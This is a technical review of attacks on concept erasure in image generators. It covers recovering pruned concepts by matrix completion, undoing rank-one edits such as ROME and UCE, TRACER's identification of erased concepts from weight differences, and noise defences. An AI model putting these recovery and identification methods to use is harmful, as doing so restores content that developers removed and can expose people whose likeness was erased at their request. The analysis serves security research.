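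Li et al. and Tae et al. provide independent evidence that concepts return after ConceptPrune. Neither group used the positions of the zeros, so their results do not confirm the 54%, which comes from Zhang et al.'s own runs. The code is public, so other researchers can repeat those runs.

### Suppressed or removed

A concept that comes back this easily may have been in the model all along. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure could work. In avoidance, the prompt no longer steers the model towards the concept, but the model can still generate it. In removal, the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept however anyone steers it.

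One study tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several kinds of probe. One probe searched for an input that would bring the concept back. In another, the original model began a picture and the erased model finished it. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept for three of the methods, and how well each method preserved unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent trains a model to do worse on the concept.

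| Test | UCE | ESD-u | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Input search | 71% | 32% | 1% |
| Original model draws the first 5 of 50 steps | 43% | 33% | 1% |
| Unrelated concepts | 75% | 70% | 52% |

The three methods seem to erase a concept almost equally well under ordinary prompts, but the probes show large differences between them. UCE seems to steer the model away from the concept, while gradient ascent seems to remove it but also badly damages everything else the model draws. A probe in which Lu and colleagues hid part of a picture and had the models fill it in was less informative. All seven methods scored between 62% and 69%, but the classifier was also given the part of the picture left visible.

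Lu and colleagues did not test ConceptPrune, which deletes weights. Li and colleagues' strongest input searches succeeded against it about 70% of the time without changing any weights, as would be expected if the pruned model avoids the concept rather than having lost it. ConceptPrune also does far less damage to unrelated concepts than gradient ascent does.

A successful input search shows that the erased model can still draw the concept with its weights unchanged. Filling the zeros by retraining is harder to interpret, because the model's knowledge of the concept may come from the new pictures or from the original model. DreamBooth can teach a generator a subject it has never seen, so its success after erasure does not prove that the erased model retained any of the concept. A convincing test would compare the time needed to restore an erased concept with the time needed to teach an unfamiliar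 one, much as Kowalczuk and colleagues compared images the model had memorised with images it had not.

The attack on ConceptPrune avoids this problem because it uses no pictures of a church and none of the pruned weights' original values. Apart from the choice of how many signs to keep, every difference between the recovered model and the erased one comes from the surviving weights and the positions of the zeros. The released file therefore still held enough information to restore about half of the lost ability to draw these objects. The other half may have been lost with the pruned weights, or a better estimate might recover more of it.

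## Transfer to other unlearning methods

Recovery after ConceptPrune depends on the unchanged weights around the zeros, but some other methods leave few weights unchanged in the matrices they edit. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless claim that their attack works "regardless of how the weights are manipulated" once the critical weights are known. That sentence is in the abstract of their preprint but not in the abstract on the conference website. Their evidence for the claim is one experiment on *SalUn* and *Scissorhands*.

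### The test on SalUn and Scissorhands

Both methods use gradients to select the weights tied to a concept and then retrain. Zhang and colleagues set the selected weights to zero and treated the result like a model pruned with ConceptPrune. The table shows how often the classifier recognised each erased object.

| Object | *Scissorhands*, erased | *Scissorhands*, recovered | *SalUn*, erased | *SalUn*, recovered |
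|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starfish | 37% | 92% | 35% | 91% |
| School bus | 15% | 79% | 18% | 83% |
| Golf ball | 23% | 76% | 24% | 80% |
| Gas pump | 29% | 71% | 31% | 74% |
| Mountain bike | 11% | 67% | 13% | 71% |
| Spider web | 26% | 63% | 25% | 68% |
| Church | 25% | 68% | 24% | 66% |
| Racket | 21% | 68% | 20% | 66% |
| Parachute | 20% | 62% | 21% | 65% |
| Candle | 17% | 66% | 14% | 63% |
| Chain saw | 13% | 48% | 13% | 50% |
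| French horn | 13% | 34% | 14% | 44% |
| Average | 21% | 66% | 21% | 68% |

These recoveries are more complete than those after ConceptPrune. The attack regained about two-thirds of the accuracy lost from the original model's 92%, compared with 55% for ConceptPrune. Gas pumps came back in more than 70% of images, up from 31% after ConceptPrune. Accuracy on the preserved classes averaged 92% after both attacks, close to the original model's 93%. Zhang and colleagues give no figure for those classes before the attack, so it is unclear whether filling the weights repaired damage here too.

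### Why the retrained values drop out

In *SalUn*, Fan and colleagues change only the selected weights. If $m$ is the mask, $\theta_o$ the original weights and $\Delta\theta$ the change made by retraining, the erased model is

$$\theta_u = m \odot (\theta_o + \Delta\theta) + (1-m) \odot \theta_o .$$

Setting the selected weights to zero removes the first term, and $\Delta\theta$ with it. This leaves $(1-m)\odot\theta_o$, the same model that a developer would get by pruning those weights. The attack therefore gives the same result whether the developer retrained, randomised or zeroed them.

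For *SalUn*, the claim is true by construction if the attacker has the right mask. The experiment tests only whether completion can fill the gaps left by a gradient-based mask as well as it fills those left by ConceptPrune.

*Scissorhands* is a harder case because its second stage changes all the weights. After resetting the selected ones, Wu and Harandi train the whole model to reduce its error on the images to be kept and increase its error on the concept. At each step, they compare the planned update with the gradient for the concept. If the update would reduce the error on the concept, they remove the part responsible. Completion therefore relies on weights that have changed from the originals, partly through training to increase the error on the concept.

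If Zhang and colleagues attacked finished *Scissorhands* models, the 66% result suggests that completion tolerates some change in the surrounding weights. However, their description is ambiguous. They write that they "prune those concept-critical weights", following the two methods, so the scores labelled as unlearned could come from models they had pruned but not retrained. In that case, the experiment would show that the attack works with other masks but would not test it on retrained weights.

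### Missing controls

The ambiguity matters for two reasons. First, the scores after erasure for *Scissorhands* and *SalUn* differ by at most three percentage points on every object, although the methods retrain models in different ways. Second, the *SalUn* scores are much higher than those in the original work. Fan and colleagues found that their models drew the erased object in only 0.18% of images, averaged over ten classes. On the six objects that both groups tested, the average was 0.3% in the original work and 21% in the attack study. Fan and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion and a ResNet-50 classifier, so a difference in measurement is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Whatever the cause, the attack started from models in which the erasure was far from complete.

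The attack also started with the correct mask, which Zhang and colleagues probably computed on the original model, as both published methods do. The experiment therefore does not show how an attacker would get that mask.

A more basic omission is the models' accuracy after the attacker zeroes the weights and before it fills them with estimates. ConceptPrune has already zeroed the weights when the attack begins, so all of the improvement comes from the estimates. *SalUn* instead retrains the model to respond to "church" as it would to another concept. The attacker first zeroes weights that this retraining may have set to redirect the prompt, and that step could bring back some churches without any estimation.

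To see how much this could matter, suppose the first weight in the row 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 has an input of 4 and retraining changed it to either −0.3 or 0.1. The table gives that weight's contribution to the output at each stage. In the last stage, the attacker has guessed the sign correctly and used 0.2, the largest surviving magnitude in the row.

| Stage | Retrained to −0.3 | Retrained to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
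| Original | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Retrained | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| Zeroed | 0 | 0 |
| Filled | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the first case, zeroing accounts for 1.2 of the 2.0 gain. In the second, zeroing does harm that the estimate has to offset. A real edit would contain both cases in unknown proportions, so the estimates could contribute less or more than the reported gain of 45 to 47 points.

Weak evidence from language models suggests that deletion alone can undo unlearning. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, a write-up of a first research project for a BlueDot Impact course, found that 4-bit rounding and magnitude pruning, which zeroes the smallest weights in a model, both brought suppressed knowledge back. Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with 4-bit rounding on ConceptPrune only. Rounding would be a stronger baseline on retrained models.

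The size of the mask is another gap. *SalUn* normally selects half of the weights, which is sparse only in a loose sense. If Zhang and colleagues had zeroed that many and kept 60% of the estimated signs, as in their main experiments, they would have replaced 30% of all the weights. Suppose the weights in a row of 1,000 follow a bell curve. The largest survivor would be about three standard deviations from zero, and giving that magnitude to 30% of the row would raise its sum of squares to

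$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 3^2 = 3.2$$

times the original. It is hard to see how a model with such inflated weights could still draw the preserved classes with 92% accuracy. They probably used a much smaller mask, or confined the attack to a few layers, but they report neither the number of weights nor the share of signs they kept.

The strong recovery on *SalUn* is also puzzling in itself. In the published supplement, Zhang and colleagues report an idealised test on ConceptPrune, where average accuracy was 6% with true magnitudes and random signs, 67% with true signs and random magnitudes, and 85% with true signs and neuron-max scaling. With estimated signs, the attack achieved 54% on ConceptPrune. The 68% for *SalUn* is about halfway between these last two results.

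ConceptPrune's preference for large weights may make signs easier to estimate and the neuron's maximum a better guess. *SalUn* ignores the size of a weight, so its masks should have been harder to fill, but they were easier. This could mean that the preference for large weights matters less than it seemed, that gradients happen to select weights with more predictable signs, or that zeroing contributed to the recovery. Zhang and colleagues don't report sign accuracy for either gradient-based method. Sign accuracy and the accuracy after zeroing alone would together do much to distinguish these explanations.

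An attacker may not want to zero retrained weights, because their current values contain information about the original ones. Sakai and Ichikawa found that weights seldom change sign even over a full training run, and erasure is usually much shorter. Completion recovered about 73% of the signs correctly after ConceptPrune. If *SalUn* flips fewer than a quarter of the signs, keeping the signs of the retrained weights would be more accurate than estimating new ones. This would not work as well for *Scissorhands*, which first resets the selected weights to random values.

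### Fine-tuning and edits to whole matrices

Because a mask of ESD's changes is nearly all ones, the objective that SoftImpute minimises loses its first term, the sum over known weights. Only the penalty on complicated matrices remains:

$$\min_M \ \lambda \lVert M \rVert_* .$$

The solution is a matrix of zeros, so an attacker who followed the procedure literally would delete the whole weight matrix.

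An attacker without the original model can't tell which weights ESD changed most, so they can't rescue the attack by marking only those. Even with a correct list, the smaller changes would remain in the unmarked weights, and together they might keep the concept suppressed. The *Scissorhands* result offers some hope that completion could work despite them, but Zhang and colleagues did not test ESD.

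Knowing which layers ESD changed could still help an attacker who has something besides the erased model. An attacker with pictures of churches could retrain only those layers, although retraining doesn't require knowing which layers changed. Someone with another model derived from the same original could check whether it contains unaltered copies of the layers.

UCE also rewrites whole matrices, so completion fails for the same reason, but its changes have more structure. UCE redirects particular text embeddings, and its equation changes each matrix by at most one rank-one pattern per redirected embedding. If a developer redirects only "Van Gogh", for example, the change touches every entry of a matrix and yet consists of a single pattern:

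$$W' = W + u v^{\top} .$$

The attacker now has to find one pattern and remove it, with no missing entries to estimate. UCE always edits the key and value matrices in cross-attention, so the attacker knows where to look.

### Undoing a rank-one edit in a language model

Youssef and colleagues provide the best evidence that someone can undo such an edit without the original weights. They studied ROME, which edits a language model by adding a change that also has the form $uv^{\top}$ to one of its matrices. They removed the inserted fact and also tried to read it from the edited matrix.

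Their reading method, EditScope, turns the language model into a decoder for its own edited matrix:

1. Choose a fixed, meaningless input of five new tokens.
2. Place an edited matrix in the model and train the other weights of one layer until the output is the word that the edit inserted.
3. Do this with 600 matrices whose edits are known.
4. Place an unfamiliar edited matrix in the model and see which word comes out.

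For ROME, the output was the inserted word in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. For kinds of fact absent from the training examples, accuracy was 87% to nearly 100%. Youssef and colleagues think this works because the edit makes the inserted word far too probable.

EditScope does not take the original matrix as input, but Youssef and colleagues made its training edits on the original model. A defender who had only the tampered model would need another source of training examples. Making further edits to the tampered matrix might supply them, though Youssef and colleagues did not test this.

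Removing the edit by deleting the $k$ strongest patterns in the matrix requires no training. The table shows how often the model returned to its original next word and how often it still produced the inserted word.

| Model | Original word, $k=1$ | Original word, $k=15$ | Inserted word, $k=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87% | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 79% | 2% |
| Llama 3 | 5% | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32% | 63% | 25% |

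Deleting one pattern was almost enough for GPT2-XL but barely helped for Llama 3. Setting $k=15$ came within about a percentage point of the best result for every model, so a defender could use that value without checking the outputs first. The attack on pruned image generators is much more sensitive to its main setting, the share of signs to keep.

The columns for $k=15$ do not add up to 100%, because the model sometimes gave neither answer. Llama 3 did this in about 14% of cases. Deleting patterns removed the false fact more reliably than it restored the true one.

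Counting only the next word also makes the restoration look slightly better than it was. In one example from Llama 3, the unedited model continued a sentence about the athlete Tim Tebow with "for the New York Mets", and the repaired model continued it with "for the New York Jets". Both continuations start with "for", so this counts as a success.

Youssef and colleagues therefore also compared the models' full probabilities for the next word, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The repair brought the models closer to the originals, reducing the average divergence from 10.07 to 0.60 for Llama 3 and from 8.99 to 1.53 for Qwen2.5. The repaired Llama 3 also did about as well as the edited model on six tests of language understanding and general knowledge, so the deleted patterns were apparently not essential for those tasks.

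### Correcting a fact and erasing a concept

Deleting the strongest patterns works on ROME because ROME adds its edit to the original matrix. Once the stronger new answer is gone, the model can produce the old one again. Pruning, however, removes scattered entries from the matrix, and deleting more of the matrix can't restore them.

UCE resembles fact-editing more closely, since it also adds a pattern that redirects a response, but its pattern may be harder to find. ROME has to make one word more likely than every alternative, which requires a strong change. UCE only has to replace one ordinary output with another, so its pattern could be weaker than many that the model relies on. An attacker who deleted the strongest patterns would then damage the model without undoing the erasure. Anyone with the original weights could check this by comparing UCE's change with the strongest patterns in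 the edited matrix, as Youssef and colleagues did for ROME.

Success is also easier to define for a fact than for a visual concept. Each edit by Youssef and colleagues concerned one subject and one relation, and they could compare the model's next word with the original one. "Church" has no single correct image, and the model has to draw many kinds of churches from prompts that may describe one without using the word. An attack on UCE could restore the response to "church" but leave related words redirected, if the developer had included them in the edit.

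### Added modules

If a developer erases a concept by adding a separate module, an attacker only needs to know where the module is, because deleting it restores the original model. The model file lists the module's weights under their own names, so an attacker can identify them by comparing the file with the standard architecture.

Merging removes this shortcut for some modules. Once a developer merges SPM's one-dimensional adapters, they become rank-one changes to the existing matrices, so the attacker is in the same position as with UCE. A gate that switches on only for certain prompts can't be merged into a fixed matrix because its effect depends on the input, so it has to remain a separate part of the model, where an attacker can find it.

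### Changes to activations

Some methods leave the learned weights unchanged and remove part of the model's activations, the values passed from one layer to the next. *ESC* (2025) describes a general method of this type that needs no training. It finds the directions in the activations that matter for the unwanted knowledge and removes them. Such an edit would be as easy to undo as an added module if it were applied to an image generator as a separate step.

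It would be very different if the developer merged the step into the weights. Let $u$ be a direction of length one in a layer's output. Removing everything that points along $u$ changes the layer's matrix to

$$W' = (I - u u^{\top})\,W ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The output of $W'$ along $u$ is now zero for every input. In a matrix with more columns than rows, such as the second feed-forward matrix, this normally stands out, because training would hardly ever produce a direction with no output at all. A singular value decomposition would reveal $u$ as a pattern of strength zero.

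The attacker could then find the direction $u$ exactly, in seconds, but still couldn't restore $u^{\top}W$, the weights that used to feed it. If we rotate the outputs so that $u$ comes first, the edit deletes the entire first row, which completion can't recover. To learn the missing weights, the attacker would need pictures of the concept, the original model or another release.

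## Identifying which concept was erased

In the recovery experiments, the attacker already knows which concept was erased, such as a church. A real developer may keep its list of erased concepts private, but someone who has both the original model and the edited one can often work out the list from the weight difference. UCE is the clearest case, because a few lines of algebra show what its weight difference contains.

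### What UCE's weight difference contains

Gandikota and colleagues choose the new key or value matrix $W'$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W'c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W'c_j - Wc_j \rVert^2 .$$

Here $E$ is the set of erased concepts, $P$ is the set of preserved ones, $c$ is a concept's text embedding, and $v_i^*$ is the new target output, such as the old output for "art". At the minimum the derivative is zero:

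$$\sum_{i \in E} (W'c_i - v_i^*)\,c_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} (W' - W)\,c_j c_j^\top = 0 .$$

Writing $W' = W + \Delta W$ and collecting the terms in $\Delta W$ gives

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i \in E} (v_i^* - Wc_i)\,c_i^\top A^{-1}, \qquad A = \sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^\top .$$

Each term in the sum is an erased concept's new target minus its old output, multiplied by its embedding and by the inverse of $A$, the second-moment matrix of all the embeddings. Gandikota and colleagues add a preservation term along every axis of the embedding space so that $A$ has an inverse. Preserved concepts have targets equal to their old outputs, so they add nothing to the sum and affect the result only through $A$.

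Every term has rank one, so the rank of the difference is at most the number of erased concepts. This holds even when the model splits a concept into several tokens (pieces of text), because UCE edits only the last token's embedding. An attacker who recognised UCE could estimate the number of erased concepts from the rank of the difference, ignoring tiny components caused by rounding.

The rows of the difference also point back to the concepts. Suppose the embedding for "church" is (2, 1, 3) and one row of the original matrix is 0.5, −0.2, 0.1, which gives an output of 1.1. The developer wants an output of 0.2 and preserves only the three axes. The formula changes the row by

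$$\frac{0.2 - 1.1}{1 + 14}\,(2, 1, 3) = (-0.12,\ -0.06,\ -0.18),$$

where 14 is the squared length of the embedding. The output falls to 0.26, and the changes are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 3, the same as the embedding. The other rows change in the same ratio, and so do all the other matrices that UCE edits.

Preserving other concepts makes the erased concept harder to identify. If the developer also preserves a concept with the embedding (0, 0, 3), the ratio becomes 2 : 1 : 0.3, whose cosine similarity to the embedding for "church" is only 0.70. An attacker doesn't know which concepts were preserved, so they can't correct for this exactly.

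The same algebra applies to newer generators that have linear cross-attention projections. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works on any architecture with these layers and still uses it as a baseline. However, the rank limit need not hold for every method derived from UCE. For example, the sparse edit in *Empty SPACE* starts from UCE's objective, but setting entries to zero can raise the rank of the difference.

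Other kinds of erasure should leave a similar trace. Each fine-tuning step changes a layer's weight rows roughly in the direction of the inputs that layer has just received, and ESD's training prompts all name the concept. ConceptPrune tends to zero weights in columns whose inputs respond to the concept. In both cases, the weight difference is concentrated on inputs that the concept activates.

### How TRACER works

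Deng and colleagues built a general method, TRACER, on this idea. It needs only the original model, the erased model, and a list of candidate words. The attacker doesn't have to know the erasure method or the number of erased concepts.

1. **Collect the differences.** TRACER computes the weight difference for each matrix and groups the changed matrices by their inputs. Matrices that receive text encodings, such as UCE's keys and values, form one group. Every other matrix forms a group of its own.
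2. **Combine them into a footprint.** Matrices in the same group can have different numbers of outputs, so TRACER replaces each difference with $\Delta W^\top \Delta W$, which describes only the input side. It can rescale these matrices so that one large edit doesn't drown out the others. Their sum, $G$, is the group's footprint.
3. **Encode the candidate words.** It puts each word into five short prompts, such as "a photo of a church", and averages the inputs that reach the group. It can also weaken the directions that many words share, so that a word doesn't score well just for resembling the rest of the list.
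4. **Score the words.** A set of words $S$ scores the share of the footprint that lies in the directions it spans:
$$\phi(S) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(P_S\, G\, P_S)}{\operatorname{tr}(G)},$$
where $P_S$ projects onto those directions and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries.
5. **Add one word at a time.** At each step TRACER selects the word that explains most of what remains, combining the scores from all the groups. It then drops overlapping entries, such as "bus" after "school bus".
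6. **Stop when confidence drops.** Confidence measures how far the best remaining word stands out from the others.

TRACER records the inputs to the changed matrices but never generates an image. It tries 24 combinations of settings for steps 2 and 3 and keeps the one that makes the leading word stand out most.

To see why step 5 matters, suppose a developer erases "church" and "golf ball", and "church" accounts for two-thirds of the footprint. Suppose also that "cathedral" has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to "church", and that neither word is related to "golf ball".

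| Word | Share explained alone | Extra share once "church" is selected |
|---|---|---|
| church | 67% | already selected |
| cathedral | 43% | 0% |
| golf ball | 33% | 33% |

A simple ranking would name churches and cathedrals. Updating the scores after the first choice gives churches and golf balls.

The confidence measure in step 6 is

$$\frac{\text{highest score} - \text{median}}{\text{75th percentile} - \text{median}} .$$

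TRACER selects 96 words and normally cuts the list where confidence falls by the largest proportion. Sometimes confidence rises at first, because removing a dominant concept makes the others easier to see. If confidence rises in at least seven of the first eight steps, TRACER cuts the list at the first fall at least 30% as large as the biggest one, measured on a logarithmic scale.

### How often TRACER names the exact set

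Deng and colleagues count a result as correct only if TRACER identifies every erased concept and no others. The table gives the share of correct results for objects, averaged over the different numbers of concepts they erased at once.

| Generator | Erasure method | Concepts erased together | Exact sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ESD | 1 to 5 | 98.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ConceptPrune | 1 to 10 | 98.5% |
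| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | UCE | 1 to 20 | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Nine others | 1 to 20, depending on the method | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | UCE | 1 to 5 | 98.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | EraseFlow | 1 to 5 | 100% |
| FLUX.1 | EraseAnything | 1 or 3 | 100% |
| FLUX.1 | ScaPre | 1 to 10 | 100% |
| CogVideoX-5B (video) | VideoEraser, Refusal | 1 or 3 | 100% each |
| Wan2.1 (video) | VideoEraser | 1 or 3 | 95.0% |
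| Wan2.1 (video) | Refusal | 1 or 3 | 100% |

TRACER did equally well on artists' styles. It made errors only with ESD, where it identified the exact set in 92% of models with ten erased styles.

These results are far better than chance, since there are about eight trillion ways to choose five names from a list of 1,000. But some of the figures disagree. For five objects erased with ESD, one table gives 94% and another 100%. For five objects erased with ConceptPrune, TRACER reportedly found the exact set in 100% of models but the right number of concepts in only 98%, which is impossible if both figures cover the same models. Deng and colleagues describe their pool of objects as a set of 20 in one place and as "Imagenette-50" in another. If the pool has 20 objects, the test with 20 erased objects has only one possible answer.

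### Comparison with probing the outputs

An attacker could instead generate images of every candidate with both models and look for the concepts that have become harder to recognise. Deng and colleagues tested this approach and another that measures the increase in the model's prediction error on sample images of each concept. They gave all three methods the number of concepts to identify and measured the share of erased concepts that each one found.

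| Erasure method | Comparing images, 1 erased | Comparing images, 5 erased | Comparing errors, 1 erased | Comparing errors, 5 erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 82% | 16% | 42% | 5% |
| UCE | 92% | 37% | 60% | 14% |
| SPEED | 76% | 39% | 78% | 42% |
| ScaPre | 90% | 52% | 80% | 48% |

TRACER found every erased concept in these tests. It took seconds and was at least 130 times faster than the alternatives, with a much larger speedup on long word lists.

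Generated images are an unreliable way to identify the erased concept because erasure also damages neighbouring concepts. Moon and colleagues give the example of a model that loses Minnie Mouse when a developer erases Mickey Mouse. An attacker who compares images sees both characters get worse and can't easily tell which one the developer chose. The weight difference is more specific, at least for UCE, because only the chosen concepts have their own terms in the sum.

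Removing parts of TRACER confirmed that most of them matter. With five concepts erased, TRACER found only 56% of the concepts for ESD and 78% to 83% for the other three methods when it ranked the words once without updating the scores. When it used a single matrix from each group, it found 84% for ESD but 95% for UCE. The high figure for UCE fits the derivation, since all of UCE's edited matrices point to the same embeddings.

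The stopping rule is more fragile. When TRACER always cut the list at the largest fall in confidence, it identified the exact set in only 64% to 80% of models, compared with 100% for the full rule. The full rule uses fixed thresholds, and Deng and colleagues don't explain how they chose them. They may have tuned the thresholds on models like those tested, although TRACER needs no labelled examples to run.

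### Conditions for a correct answer

TRACER can only return words on its list. The standard list for objects is the 1,000 ImageNet class names, which include every object that Deng and colleagues erased. They also built a list of 73,406 entries and used most of it to measure speed, but they don't report accuracy for it separately. If the right word is missing, TRACER will presumably return related words instead, which could still help an attacker.

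An extension builds phrases of up to three words from the text encoder's vocabulary. It covers only words the encoder treats as a single token, so it would miss many unusual surnames. Deng and colleagues don't report results for the extension.

Their scenario also assumes that erasure is the only difference between the two models. If a company erased churches from a public model and also improved its image quality, the footprint would include unrelated changes. The stopping rule always keeps at least one word, so TRACER would name a concept even if the company had erased nothing. Testing it on ordinary fine-tuned models would show how often such false positives occur, but Deng and colleagues don't include this test.

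The work is a preprint, and Deng and colleagues promise to release the code only once a venue accepts the paper. Xiaolong Ma and Geng Yuan co-wrote both this paper and the study of recovery after pruning, so the two papers are not evidence from separate groups.

### What the attacker gains

The recovery attack on pruned models lacks a first step, identifying the erased concept, and TRACER can't supply it because it needs the original weights. Anyone who has those weights can already generate the erased concept, such as churches. An attacker who lacks them has a reason to fill in the weights that pruning set to zero, but can't compute the difference between the original and edited weights that TRACER analyses.

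An attacker might be able to identify the erased concept from a pruned model without the original model. They could try many words and see which ones most strongly activate the columns with the most zeros. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested this.

Research on other kinds of models suggests that identification without the original model is sometimes possible. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used only the unlearned model to infer which class a developer had removed from small image classifiers. Their datasets have only ten classes each, so the attacker had few candidates. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) looked for traces of fine-tuning in language models without the original weights, and their success ranged from perfect to nearly random depending on the model.

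An attacker could also prompt the edited model for each candidate concept and note which ones it fails to generate. This works for churches, which any general image generator should be able to generate. But if the model failed to imitate a little-known painter, the attacker couldn't tell whether the developer had erased the style or the model had never learned it.

An attacker who already has the original model learns from TRACER which concepts the developer erased without disclosing them. If a provider has erased several people at their request, the weight difference may single them out from everyone else the original model can draw. The attacker could then use the original to make pictures of them. This harm doesn't depend on any weakness in the erasure, because comparing the two models could reveal the people's names even if the edited model never drew them again.

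A similar leak was already known in image classifiers. In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after unlearning. They could infer the class of the removed data from changes in the predictions. They could also reconstruct what a removed image looked like if they had both sets of weights, because the weight difference approximates the gradient for that image. Zheng and colleagues write that when someone has asked a company to delete their data, an attacker can link that person to the deleted data, which defeats the purpose of the request.

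Zheng and colleagues consider access to both models unrealistic in many settings, because a company usually replaces the old model with the new one. This reasoning applies less to open image generators, because the original public model stays available after a developer edits it, and anyone can compare the two.

TRACER is motivated partly by the case of a protected person, but it has not been tested on that case. Deng and colleagues left out face erasure because the methods they tried also damaged other content, which made the models a poor test. The closest evidence comes from artists' styles, since an artist's name is also a person's name. Celebrities are also a common target for erasure, making up 10 of the 33 concepts in Moon and colleagues' benchmark. An attacker could easily compile a list of famous people to search, but a private individual's name is less likely to be on it.

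## Hiding the edit locations

A developer who wants to keep using pruning can try to make the pruned weights look like ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues propose filling the pruned positions with small random numbers instead of zeros. They draw the numbers from a bell curve centred on zero:

$$W'_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_M^2) \quad \text{wherever } M_{ij} = 1.$$

The spread, or standard deviation $\sigma_M$, sets the typical size of the numbers. In the row that pruning turned into 0, −0.2, 0.1, the zero might become 0.004. Zhang and colleagues call this Gaussian obfuscation. It needs no training and relies on the ordinary weights in each layer also roughly following a bell curve around zero.

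The noise has random signs, so it should not bring the concept back. It also does little further harm unless its values are large. If pruning removes the largest 2% of each row, as in the earlier illustration, the average square of the pruned weights is about seven times that of all the weights. Noise with the same spread as all the weights then adds only about a seventh to the squared error from pruning. Noise with a little over three times that spread makes the squared error 2.5 times as large.

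### How well noise hides an edit

Zhang and colleagues measure concealment by the chance that a weight close to zero is an edited one. Let $\alpha$ be the share of weights that the developer edited, and suppose an attacker looks at every weight between $-w$ and $w$. A number drawn from a bell curve with spread $\sigma$ lands in that window with probability

$$q(\sigma) = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{w}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

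where erf is the error function, a standard way to write areas under a bell curve. Of all the weights, a share $\alpha\,q(\sigma_M)$ are edited and in the window, and a share $(1-\alpha)\,q(\sigma_U)$ are unedited and in the window, where $\sigma_U$ is the spread of the unedited weights. The chance that a weight in the window is an edited one is therefore

$$p(w) = \frac{\alpha\, q(\sigma_M)}{\alpha\, q(\sigma_M) + (1-\alpha)\, q(\sigma_U)} .$$

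For illustration, suppose that the developer edited 5% of the weights, the ordinary spread is 0.03 and the window is 0.001. An unedited weight then lands in the window 2.7% of the time. With a noise spread of 0.001, an edited weight lands there 68% of the time, which gives

$$p = \frac{0.05 \times 0.68}{0.05 \times 0.68 + 0.95 \times 0.027} \approx 57\%.$$

| Noise spread | Share of weights in the window that are edited | Share of edited weights that the window catches |
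|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 57% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 8% |
| 0.03 | 5% | 3% |

At a noise spread of 0.03, looking near zero doesn't help the attacker, because edited weights make up 5% of the weights there, the same share as in the whole matrix. The last column matters because an attacker needs to find most of the edited weights as well as avoid false alarms, though it isn't part of Zhang and colleagues' formula.

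A developer could easily put the wrong value of $\alpha$ into the formula. Zhang and colleagues define it as the global fraction of modified weights. ConceptPrune edits about 0.12% of the whole model. With that value and a noise spread of 0.001, only 3% of the weights in the window would be edited. But an attacker who knows the method will look only at the second feed-forward matrices, where Chavhan and colleagues found that it prunes between 1% and 3% of the weights. With $\alpha$ at 2%, 34% of the weights in the window would be edited.

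The formula also covers only windows around zero, so it wrongly implies that more noise always hides the edits better. Once the noise spread exceeds that of the ordinary weights, more noise makes the edits easier to find. With a noise spread of 0.1, fewer than 2% of the weights in the window are edited, but about 95% of the weights larger than 0.1 in magnitude are. An attacker could find about a third of the edits by looking for these large weights instead of small ones.

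### Results on defended models

Zhang and colleagues tested six noise levels on the same twelve objects as before and attacked the defended models at two of those levels. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the erased objects.

| Noise level | Defended model | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 8% | 6% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 9% | not reported |
| $10^{-4}$ | 10% | not reported |
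| $10^{-3}$ | 9% | not reported |
| $10^{-2}$ | 7% | 11% |
| $10^{-1}$ | 2% | not reported |

The concept stays erased at the first five noise levels. Noise at the highest level also harms the rest of the model's output, so the 2% there does not indicate better erasure. Without the defence, the attack had raised accuracy to 54%, so 6% and 11% look like a clear success.

The size of the noise is unclear because the main text describes the six levels as variances, while the table in the supplement labels the same numbers as standard deviations. A variance is the square of a standard deviation, so the standard deviation at the lowest level could be 0.001 or one millionth. At that level, the defended models' scores match those of the undefended models to the percentage point for all twelve objects. This fits a standard deviation of one millionth better, unless the column repeats the earlier scores.

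If the spread was one millionth, the defence should have failed at the lowest noise level. With the illustrative values, 99.7% of the edited weights would lie within three millionths of zero, and 99.8% of the weights in that range would be edited. An attacker could clear those positions, estimate the missing weights as before and expect to recover about as much as without the defence. If the numbers are variances, the lowest level is harder to attack, but the level of $10^{-2}$ means a spread of 0.1, at which many edited weights would stand out by their size. On either reading, the attack failed at a noise level that should have left many of the edits visible.

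The most likely explanation is that the attacker in this experiment did not adapt to the defence. Zhang and colleagues do not describe how the attacker found the edit locations in the defended models. An attacker who searched only for exact zeros would have found almost none and left the models nearly unchanged. But they report that, at the lowest noise level, recognition of starfish fell from 32% to 4% and recognition of rackets rose from 4% to 30%. The attack must therefore have replaced weights, but it should have worked much better with the right mask.

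The attack may have treated the noise as real weights and kept its random signs. In the idealised test, random signs with the true magnitudes gave the same average accuracy as here, 6%, although rackets reached only 5% in that test. The attack might also have marked too many ordinary weights as edited and damaged the model by replacing them. Accuracy on the preserved classes would help check for such damage, but Zhang and colleagues do not report it for the attacked models.

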